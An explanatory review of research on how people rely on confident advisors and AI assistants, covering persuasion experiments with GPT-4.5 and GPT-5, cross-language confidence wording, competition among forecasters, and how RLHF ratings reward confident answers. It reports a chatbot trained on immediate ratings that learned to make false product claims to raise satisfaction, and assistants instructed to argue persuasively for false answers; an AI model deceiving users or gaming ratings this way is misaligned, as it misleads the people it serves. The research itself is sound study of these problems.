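Jones and colleagues tested whether people notice that an assistant is unreliable when nobody tells them. In their first experiment, 123 American psychology students answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and said how sure they were. Intuition often gives the wrong answer to these questions, and average accuracy was 49%. One question asked when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day would be half as big as on day 10. The correct answer is day 9, but day 5 is tempting.

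Each student then discussed five of the questions with the AI model GPT-4.5, each for up to five minutes. The researchers had instructed the model to argue for an assigned answer as persuasively as it could and allowed it to make false claims. The students knew only that they were talking to "an advisor" who might not always be correct. In the first four conversations, the model argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. After each of these conversations, students answered again and learned the correct answer. In the fifth conversation, the model always argued against the student's own answer, and the researchers recorded whether the student switched.

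The second experiment repeated the first with 128 students and no feedback. The third assigned feedback at random. It also changed the last question from one the student was unsure about to the one they were surest of and had answered correctly, so the assistant had to talk them out of a right answer. The fourth experiment compared a newer model, GPT-5, with human advisors. Its last question was again one that people felt sure about, but half of them had it wrong. The table shows how often people adopted the advisor's answer to the last question.

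| Experiment | Feedback | Last question | Advisor always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Unsure | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | No | Unsure | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | Yes | Sure and right | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 | No | Sure and right | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4, AI advisor | Yes | Sure | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4, human advisor | Yes | Sure | 51% | 45% | – |

In the third experiment, people who learned the correct answers followed the reliable assistant 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. Those who did not learn them followed the unreliable assistant 48% of the time and the reliable one 38%, a difference that could easily be chance. Nearly half of this group gave up a correct answer they had been about 95% sure of to follow an assistant that had been wrong all four times.

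Feedback did not always stop people from following a wrong assistant. In the first experiment, 61% of the students adopted the assistant's answer after seeing it proved wrong four times in a row. Some of them would have switched by chance. Jones and colleagues assume that a person with confidence *c*, where 0 is a pure guess and 1 is certainty, does so with probability (1 − *c*)/2. Average confidence on the last question was 21%, which gives a chance rate of about 40%, roughly 20 points below the observed rate. In the third experiment, chance switching was under 3%, and the share of people who followed the assistant after it had been proved wrong, 21%, was not significantly above chance. Having an answer of their own seems to have protected people from bad advice about as much as the assistant's bad record did.

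Students in the first experiment noticed how accurate their assistant was. Asked how likely they would be to follow its advice in a real situation, they gave the assistant that was always wrong 2.5 out of 7 and the one that was always right 4.1. In the second experiment, which gave no feedback, students correctly judged that the reliable assistant had made fewer false statements than the unreliable one, but they followed both equally. Students also had trouble telling why an assistant was wrong. Those who had used the one that was always wrong thought honest mistakes and instructions to mislead were about equally likely.

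In the third experiment, some conversations were also replaced with a single line that gave the assistant's answer and no reasons. These hints persuaded 17% of people, compared with 42% for conversations. Feedback reduced reliance on bad hints as well: 25% followed a hint after four correct ones, and 6% after four wrong ones. People may therefore learn an assistant's record without developing anything like personal trust in it. Conversation adds persuasion, which the assistant could use for either answer.

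### Human advisors and true claims

In the fourth experiment, 123 people got advice from another participant and 140 from GPT-5, and all of them learned the correct answer each time. Across the five conversations, people ended up agreeing with the AI 83% of the time and with the human advisors 65% of the time. The AI was already more persuasive in the first conversation, before either kind of advisor had a track record. Among people who initially disagreed, it persuaded 83%, while the human advisors persuaded 50%.

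The human advisors were other members of the public who had to defend whichever answer the researchers gave them, and they often knew no more than their listeners. One argued that a balloon's helium "makes it defy gravity". The AI's messages were about four times as long and used far more mathematics. The AI argued better than untrained strangers, which may be weak evidence of how people would weigh its advice against a doctor's. The researchers had not said who the advisor was, but 94% of those talking to the AI realised it was an AI.

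A good record also helped the AI more than it helped human advisors. The AI persuaded 90% of people after four right answers and 55% after two right and two wrong. Human advisors with the same records persuaded 51% and 45%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Jones and colleagues suggest that human advisors who were right may have undone the benefit by explaining their answers badly.

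Users may not be able to reliably spot a false answer by how well an AI assistant defends it. In the first experiment, the assistant won 82% of students over to false answers on the last question and 76% to true ones, a difference that was not significant. When Jones and colleagues pooled the first and last conversations from all four experiments, AI assistants succeeded 81% of the time with true answers and 71% with false ones. Nearly all of that advantage came from people who were already sure. The estimated advantage was about 1 percentage point for someone 50% confident and 17 points for someone 90% confident, because people who were sure and right resisted, while people who were sure and wrong changed their minds almost as easily as people who were less sure.

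This offers little protection to someone who asks an assistant about something they don't know. It also did not appear with the one-line hints, so a false claim may be easier to spot only when the assistant has to explain it. On the sourdough question, for example, GPT-4.5 gave up in 54% of the conversations in which it had to defend day 5, because anyone who works backwards from day 10 can see that day 5 is wrong. Few questions about medicine or law include enough information to check the answer this way.

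Students who scored higher on need for cognition were harder to persuade, whereas in Price and Stone's research such students had favoured the overconfident advisor more. Students who rated their own expertise in a subject higher were no harder to persuade.

### What these experiments leave open

Jones and colleagues varied the assistant's accuracy and whether people got feedback, but not how confident the assistant sounded. The instructions to be persuasive presumably made it sound fairly confident throughout. The experiments therefore cannot show whether fewer people would have kept following an equally accurate assistant that hedged, or whether the assistant's confident tone made people more likely to stop following it once they saw its errors.

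The assistants also differed from those in ordinary use. The model in the first three experiments, GPT-4.5, has since been withdrawn, and it was instructed to make its errors. An assistant that errs by accident may argue less skilfully for its mistakes and may sometimes notice them. But ordinary assistants are wrong much less often. If people without feedback can't tell an assistant that is always wrong from one that is always right, they are unlikely to tell one that is right 80% of the time from one that is right 95% of the time.

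Other features of the design probably made people easier to persuade. Nobody earned money for correct answers, and the researchers excluded anyone who admitted looking things up, so participants could not check answers as they might have at home. All five conversations took place in one session. People who use an assistant for months might pick up clues to its reliability that five short conversations don't provide.

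### Confident wording in four languages

The best evidence on confidence itself comes from *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025). The researchers had three AI models answer about 7,500 exam questions in each of five languages and asked them to include a phrase such as "I think" or "it's definitely". Paid raters sorted the phrases from GPT-4o, the most accurate model, into weak, moderate and strong, and a classifier trained on their ratings sorted the remaining phrases. The researchers then counted how often answers with strong phrases were wrong.

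Next, the researchers recruited 45 bilingual people for each of three languages, French, German and Japanese. Each person saw 30 hard geography questions, such as the capital of Kiribati, in English and 30 in the other language. For each question, they saw only the opening of an AI's reply ("I think it's…") and chose whether to rely on the reply or look up the answer themselves. Since they did not see the AI's answer, they had little to go on except the wording and their own knowledge of the subject.

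| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People relied on strongly worded replies | 66% | 55% | 62% | 79% |
| Strongly worded answers that were wrong, GPT-4o | 11% | 16% | 15% | 15% |
| Estimated share both wrong and relied on, GPT-4o | 7% | 9% | 10% | 12% |
| Strongly worded answers that were wrong, Llama 3.1 8B | 38% | 63% | 77% | 70% |
| Estimated share both wrong and relied on, Llama 3.1 8B | 25% | 34% | 48% | 55% |

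Rathi and colleagues estimate the share of confident answers that are both wrong and relied on by multiplying the share that are wrong by the share that people rely on. For GPT-4o in English, 0.66 × 0.11 gives about 7 confident answers in 100. This assumes that people rely on wrong answers as readily as on right ones, which is close to what Jones and colleagues found when people got no feedback. But the reliance figures come from geography questions and the error figures from exams, so the products only roughly estimate how often real users are misled.

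The strong phrases were a poor guide to accuracy. GPT-4o was slightly more accurate when it used them than when it hedged, and the two Llama models, which are smaller and free to download, were no more accurate. All three models date from 2024, and the error rates of current ones will differ. The figures for how people respond to confident wording may stay accurate for longer.

Japanese speakers hedge more in ordinary conversation, and the models also hedged more in Japanese, where 59% of GPT-4o's phrases about certainty were weak ones. Yet the same bilingual people relied more on an answer in Japanese than in English when it included a weak, moderate or strong phrase about certainty. If everyone says "I think" out of politeness, the phrase is a poor guide to how sure the speaker is.

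People relied more on plain replies such as "The answer is…" than on strongly worded ones, and models rarely say how certain they are unless asked. An ordinary unhedged answer therefore already gets most of the benefit of sounding sure, without a "definitely" that the user could later hold against the assistant.

### Where the findings on human advisors carry over

Several results from studies of human advisors also appear in research on AI. Without feedback, participants in Sah and colleagues' study of human advisors and students in Jones and colleagues' study of AI followed right and wrong advisors about equally. Feedback reduced the influence of wrong advisors in both studies but did not eliminate it. People in both studies also kept following advice from sources they rated poorly.

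People who don't know the outcome rely more on confidently worded answers, as both the confidence heuristic and the presumption of calibration predict. In Kim and colleagues' study, people agreed somewhat less with a medical search engine when it hedged in the first person, and Rathi and colleagues note that people rely less on a model that hedges. The Japanese results suggest that listeners judge a phrase against how people usually speak, which limits the prediction. The experiments on human advisors mostly used English, so they could not have shown this.

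It is less clear that confidence discourages checking. Participants in a study by Sah and colleagues paid for fewer checks on a confident advisor. With AI, the nearest equivalent is the choice to rely on an answer or look it up, and people did rely on most of the replies that were strongly worded. But Yazan and colleagues found that checking was mainly a personal habit, at least when a search was free and one click away. They did not vary the chatbot's confidence, so they could not measure how much a sure tone would sway the people who check only sometimes, about a quarter of the sample.

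Pescetelli and Yeung's participants learned which human advisors were better without feedback, by comparing the advice with their own opinions. Contrary to one prediction, Jones and colleagues' students did not learn which assistants were better, and the design explains much of the difference. Students had been right on exactly two of the four opening questions, and every assistant agreed with them on two, so they could not judge an assistant's quality by how often it agreed with them. Their confidence did not help either, since 45% of the answers that people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. On everyday subjects, people's firm beliefs are more often right, so a user might notice a bad assistant sooner.

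None of these AI experiments tested the central claim of the calibration hypothesis under realistic feedback. When Warren and colleagues told people whether a chatbot's answer was right, trust fell on average by 0.57 points on a five-point scale among those who had seen a high-confidence rating and by 0.41 among those who had seen a low one. The difference is in the direction the hypothesis predicts, but the answer's correctness mattered much more. Trust rose by 0.45 points after a correct answer and fell by 1.42 after a wrong one. The feedback was unrealistic because participants learned within minutes whether the answer was right, from researchers they had no reason to doubt.

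A user who follows an AI assistant's legal advice may not learn the result until a year later, and by then may have forgotten how confident the assistant sounded. To test whether the assistant still loses credibility for overconfidence, researchers would have to vary its wording and its accuracy separately, as Sah and colleagues did with human advisors. They would then have to delay the results, make them explainable by other causes, or withhold them.

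## Whether competition rewards overconfident advisors and assistants

A user who cannot tell that an assistant is overconfident may still be protected if other people can. Customers compare advisors, remember bad advice and warn each other, so an overconfident advisor might eventually lose business even if each customer checks very little. But customers usually choose an advisor before they know who is right, and an advisor who admits doubt may lose the sale to a rival who doesn't.

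### Selling advice

Radzevick and Moore (2011), in *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)*, ran three experiments in which advisors tried to sell their advice. In the first, advisors competed for customers. In the second, each customer dealt with only one advisor. Advisors were overconfident in both, and their overconfidence helped them sell, but they were more overconfident when they had competitors.

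A 2009 New Scientist article, quoted in Crossing Wall Street's *Humans prefer cockiness to expertise*, describes what seem to be the same two experiments. Volunteers earned cash for guessing people's weights from photographs. In each of eight rounds, they bought advice from one of four other volunteers. According to Dan Ariely, a behavioural economist, the advisors gave their advice as percentages. An advisor might put 70% on 170 to 179 pounds and spread the rest over other bands. Before buying, the guessers could see how confident each advisor was, but not which weights the advisor favoured.

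The more confident advisors attracted more buyers from the start, and advisors gave increasingly precise answers over the rounds. This increase in precision disappeared when customers could only take or leave the advice of a single advisor. In later rounds, customers tended to avoid advisors who had been wrong, but their preference for confidence outweighed this. Suppose a customer takes 10 percentage points off an advisor's stated confidence for each past error. The customer would treat a claim of 90% from an advisor with two errors as 70%, and would still choose that advisor over one with no errors who claims 60%.

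In the first round, customers could judge advisors only by their confidence, so their choice was reasonable. Eight rounds also gave them little chance to learn. If an advisor claims 80% and is right half the time, customers need about 13 outcomes on average to reach odds of 20 to 1 that the claim is false. The experiments therefore show that competition rewards overconfidence early on, but a longer game might have ended differently.

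In Radzevick and Moore's third experiment, some advisors were better than others, which gave customers more reason to look for the good ones. Competition still made advisors overconfident.

Customers may also ignore information they already have about the quality of advice. In *Using Advice Without Considering Its Quality* (Bregolin, Hopfensitz and Panova, 2026), 307 people guessed the colour of a ball drawn from a jar in which six or seven of the ten balls were green. A computerised advisor was equally likely to be perfect or defective, and a defective one was right half the time. The first piece of advice was free, and participants could then buy more for 1% of the prize for a correct guess.

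If seven balls are green and the advisor says "blue", the chance that the advisor is perfect falls from 50% to 38%, and a second piece of advice is no longer worth buying. Yet participants bought as often after "blue" as after "green". About half never changed their opinion of the advisor. Many others repeated their choice from the previous round if it had gone well, even though each round brought new advisors. The advisors in this experiment did not state their confidence, and participants had to infer quality from the advice alone, which is harder than seeing an advisor proved wrong.

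### Why rivals push each other to extremes

An advisor with no competitors only has to convince the customer that the advice is better than the customer's own guess. An advisor with three competitors has to look better than all of them, which could explain why precision rose only when advisors competed. Moore and Bazerman (2022), in *Leadership & overconfidence*, call this a confidence "arms race". If every candidate for a job or office sounds as sure as possible, confidence no longer helps anyone choose between them.

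Competition can make exaggeration rational even for forecasters who are scored on accuracy. A 2007 paper by Kenneth Lichtendahl and Robert Winkler uses game theory to reach this conclusion, according to a summary by Steve LeCompte, who reviews investment research. For example, suppose two forecasters both know that a stock has a 70% chance of rising, and a prize goes to whoever gets the better Brier score. If one says 70%, the other can say 71% and win whenever the stock rises. The first would then do better to say 72%, and so on until both say 100%. Neither then gains by lowering their forecast, because a lower forecast wins only if the stock falls, a 30% chance, while matching the rival gives an even share of the prize.

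A forecaster scored alone has no reason to exaggerate. The expected Brier score (lower is better) is 0.21 for an honest 70% and 0.30 for a claim of 100%. The incentive to exaggerate comes from awarding the prize on one forecast. The table shows how often the honest forecaster would have the better total score over a longer series of such stocks, if their results are independent.

| Number of forecasts | Honest forecaster beats a rival who says 100% | Honest forecaster beats a rival who says 80% |
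|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 10 | 85% | 62% |
| 50 | 99% | 78% |
| 100 | Over 99.9% | 84% |

A long record therefore exposes wild exaggeration quickly, but a forecaster who adds 10 points to every figure still wins about one contest in nine after 100 forecasts and ties about one in twenty. These are the most favorable conditions for honest forecasters, because someone scores every forecast and customers care only about the score.

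### Exaggerating on purpose

Some advisors exaggerate sincerely because, like everyone else, they overrate their own estimates. Gaertig and Simmons note that others may exaggerate knowingly, because they expect to be rewarded for confidence or penalized for uncertainty. In support of that belief, Gaertig and Simmons cite work by Van Zant and experiments by Price and Stone and by Radzevick and Moore.

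Customers can find it hard to tell sincere exaggeration from deliberate exaggeration. Moore and Bazerman describe a theory by William von Hippel and Robert Trivers that people who believe their own exaggerations are more convincing, because people who are faking may waver. If so, competition would favour advisors who sincerely overrate themselves.

Knowing that confidence is unearned does not always stop people from betting on it. In an experiment that Moore and Bazerman describe, researchers told some people they had done well on a maths test and others they had done badly, regardless of their real scores. Both groups then did about equally well on a second test. Observers who knew the researchers had assigned confidence at random still bet on the confident group, and lost money.

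### Weather forecasters and pundits

Overconfidence can persist in weather forecasting even though forecasters give probabilities every day and viewers can see whether it rained. Graph Paper Diaries' *The Signal and the Noise Chapter 4* (2016), which takes its figures from Nate Silver's book on prediction, shows that commercial forecasts were less reliable than government ones. When the National Weather Service gave a 100% chance of rain, it rained about 98% of the time. The figure was 92% for the Weather Channel, a commercial broadcaster, and 68% for local television stations.

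*Accuracy of three major weather forecasting services* (Olson, 2014) notes that most American forecasts start from the National Weather Service's data, so local stations could have given forecasts that were almost perfectly calibrated at this level. Their viewers needed little evidence to notice the miscalibration. A viewer who takes "100%" to mean 98% needs only about five such forecasts, on average, to reach odds of 20 to 1 that the true figure is 68%.

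Either viewers did not notice or they did not mind enough to change channels. A seven-month study of television stations in Kansas City, quoted on the blog Overcoming Bias, suggests employers did not mind either. One station manager said the station did not evaluate accuracy when hiring meteorologists and that presentation mattered more. Another said that accuracy was not a big deal to viewers and that they cared only about the next day. When asked directly, every manager and meteorologist said accuracy mattered, but none could say what they had done to measure it.

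WFXT in Boston cut its five-day forecast to four days, partly because its chief meteorologist, Kevin Lemanowicz, felt more confident about the shorter period. According to Next TV's *Is Your Weatherman Off the Mark?*, viewers called to complain, and the station soon restored the fifth day. A rough forecast for the fifth day may be better than none, so the complaints do not show that viewers wanted false certainty. Grenci argues in an essay that the public does demand definite forecasts, but blames this partly on weathercasters, who present every day of the coming week with a neat icon and two temperatures.

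Public criticism can also push forecasters from one error to another. In a comment on the Graph Paper Diaries post, a reader from the American Northwest recalls that newspapers criticised forecasters after schools closed for snow that never came, and that the forecasters then failed to warn of storms that trapped workers in their offices. The complaints gave them a reason to avoid repeating their latest embarrassment rather than to be calibrated.

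Pundits and financial commentators face even less pressure. Christopher Chabris, a psychologist, told Big Think that people usually choose between such forecasters without knowing their records, and prefer the more decisive one even when they know the records. Radzevick and Moore cite a 2009 article in Barron's, a financial magazine, about the television stock-picker Jim Cramer, headlined "Cramer's star outshines his stock picks".

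Politicians can avoid having a record by promising nothing specific. Moore and Bazerman point out that it was safer for Joe Biden to promise to "build back better" than to promise a particular rate of economic growth. They also cite a study by Harold Zullow and Martin Seligman in which the more optimistic candidate won nine of ten American presidential elections. But candidates with better prospects have more reason to be optimistic, so the study does not show that optimism won the elections.

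These cases suggest that frequent public results are not enough to make a market reward calibration. Customers also have to care about it, and someone has to track how accurate the forecasts are. The evidence is thin, though, because most of it comes from anecdotes and interviews, and none of it compares the audiences of calibrated and overconfident forecasters over time.

### Ratings that come before the outcome

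AI developers also compete for the approval of people who do not yet know whether an answer is right. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common training method, people compare pairs of answers and choose the one they prefer. Developers train a reward model to predict these choices, then train the assistant to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. A rater who chooses on first reading is in much the same position as a customer who buys advice without feedback on its accuracy.

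Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, tested a publicly available reward model on short openings to answers about capital cities. Its average score was 4.03 for plain statements, 0.82 for expressions of certainty such as "I'm certain it's", and −1.86 for hedges. In the human choices used to train the model, hedges appeared in 5.02% of rejected answers and 4.47% of chosen ones, and expressions of certainty appeared in 2.95% of rejected answers and 2.72% of chosen ones. The raters therefore disliked hedging but did not favour emphatic certainty. The differences in the human data are small, and the reward model's penalty for hedges looks much larger.

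Zhou and colleagues compared models from 2023 or earlier. The versions without this training hedged more often than they expressed certainty, and the trained versions did the opposite.

*Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) studied 10,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two models' answers to the same question. An AI model judged which answer in each pair showed more of a given trait. The paper then measured how closely each trait matched the users' votes, on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means the trait was unrelated to the votes.

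| The answer… | Match with users' votes |
|---|---|
| Has more structured formatting | 0.17 |
| Is longer | 0.16 |
| Is more factually correct | 0.11 |
| Makes more confident statements | 0.10 |
| Admits its limitations or uncertainty more | −0.05 |
| Is shorter and more concise | −0.09 |

Voters rewarded confident statements almost as much as correct ones. Some of this could be sensible, because confident answers may be right more often, and the figures do not separate the effect of confidence from that of correctness. The results also fit those of Zhou and colleagues if "confident statements" includes plain, unhedged sentences.

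### Ratings that come after the outcome

If early ratings cause the problem, later ones should reduce it. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *RLHS* with chatbots that advised shoppers. The chatbot could see the features of three products, and the shopper had to ask about them. The researchers trained one version of the chatbot on ratings given straight after the conversation. For the other, which used a method they call reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, an AI model first simulated what the shopper would buy and whether it met their needs, and the rating came after that. In both cases, another AI model stood in for the human raters.

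When the chatbot was trained on immediate ratings, its satisfaction scores rose while shoppers' real outcomes got worse. It learned to make false claims, such as that a television had 8K resolution when none of those on offer did. The version trained on hindsight ratings answered that none had it.

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people to shop with one chatbot or the other. Participants rated the service from 1 to 5 after deciding, and again after buyers learned whether the product met their requirements. Buyers could then return the product. The outcome score is −1 for a product that fails the buyer's requirements, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for the cheapest suitable product.

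| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average outcome score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two chatbots almost the same before they knew the outcome, but the ratings differed by more than a full point afterward. A company that compared the chatbots only on immediate ratings would have had no reason to prefer the honest one.

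This is good evidence that the timing of a rating matters, but the chatbots were small and the outcomes were unusually easy to judge. A shopper can see immediately whether a television has 8K resolution, but it may take years to learn whether career advice was good. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture such cases. The chatbots also made false claims about products, which is a cruder error than claiming 95% confidence when 80% would be right.

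Developers can reward calibration more directly if they know the right answers. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) describes training in which a model states an answer and its confidence, and earns a reward for being correct plus a reward based on the Brier score. If the model's chance of being right is *p* and it states confidence *q*, its expected penalty is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*²

This is smallest when *q* = *p*, so the model does best by stating its true chance.

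*Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) proposes a penalty equal to the absolute gap between the model's confidence and the outcome, without squaring it. If an answer has probability *p* of being right and the model states confidence *q*, the expected penalty is *p*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *p*)*q*. For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, this is 0.42 if the model states 70% and 0.30 if it states 100%. A penalty meant to prevent overconfidence would encourage it whenever the model is more likely right than wrong. The paper also notes that developers usually don't have a correct answer to compare with when the question is open-ended, which limits the penalty with or without squaring.

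### What repeat customers and testers can do

The opposing case is that AI companies want people to come back, and people who regret following an assistant's advice may not. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) gives a mathematical version of this argument. In one of its models, several providers with their own goals each commit to how their assistant will converse. The user sees these commitments and picks the assistant that will serve her best on average. Competition then gives her nearly as good a result as she would get from an assistant that fully shared her goals.

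*Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (2026) makes the choice more realistic by assuming that users first try several assistants and learn how helpful each one is on the questions they care about. But users have to be able to tell which assistant serves them best, and the shoppers who rated the two chatbots 3.74 and 3.69 could not tell until they saw the results of their purchases.

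Many users have more than one assistant. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) surveyed 388 people in late 2025, mostly through technology forums. Of the 170 who gave complete answers about the assistants they used, 82% used at least two. These users can easily check some answers by asking a second assistant. If two assistants are each right 80% of the time and make mistakes independently, the second will correctly answer 80% of the questions the first gets wrong, and the user will see them disagree on those questions. The check is weaker if the assistants tend to make the same mistakes.

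Users in the survey also named their biggest frustration, and the most common answer, from 22% of 170 people, was hallucination, meaning made-up facts or sources. But only 9% of 159 people named better accuracy as the feature they most wanted, compared with 16% who named image or video generation.

The survey provides little evidence that assistants lose users because of overconfidence. Of the 14 people who had switched to Claude as their main assistant, 11 came from ChatGPT, but Awan and colleagues did not ask whether wrong answers were the reason. ChatGPT users rated its interface as the most important reason for choosing it. Those who had started with ChatGPT rated it 4.16 out of 5, compared with 2.82 for those who had started with another assistant, so habit may keep people using an assistant despite its errors. These respondents were also unusually keen users, with about 80% using AI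 chat daily.

Companies that buy AI services can check calibration more easily than individual users can. One user needs about 800 checked answers to detect that an assistant claiming 95% confidence is right only 93% of the time, but a firm with 800 employees needs only one from each, provided that someone collects the results. Awan and colleagues cite a 2025 survey of 150 technical leaders by the investment firm Menlo Ventures, which found that Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI in the business market and that most organisations used several models. This shows that business customers switch providers, but not that they favour calibrated models.

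Even experts may prefer impressive answers. Findeis and colleagues also examined 10,000 pairs of answers that both experts and non-experts had judged. Experts preferred longer answers only slightly less strongly than non-experts did (0.30 to 0.32, compared with 0.37).

Published tests can save users from each having to check a model's accuracy themselves, but their effect depends on what they measure. A test that counts only right answers gives a model no points for saying that it doesn't know, while a guess with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.3 points on average. Tests that penalise wrong answers, such as the hallucination measure from Artificial Analysis, remove this incentive to guess. If such tests put pressure on developers, we would expect improvements like OpenAI's large gain on that measure from one model to the next, though other changes could also explain that gain.

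When a public ranking is based on users' votes, people again rate answers before they know the outcome. In April 2025, the version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick on Chatbot Arena was different from the one the public could download. Findeis and colleagues compared the two versions' answers and found that the Arena version's were almost always longer and more enthusiastic.

Clients can also put pressure on advisors by rating them. In the *Keeping a Clean Reputation* experiment, advisors had a financial reason to make clients overvalue a jar, and knew that clients would rate them. The prospect of ratings made advisors more honest, but only if they did not have to disclose their conflict of interest. When they had to disclose it, they skewed their estimates in their own favour, apparently because clients already expected biased advice. A chatbot's standing notice that it can make mistakes might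 weaken the effect of ratings in the same way.
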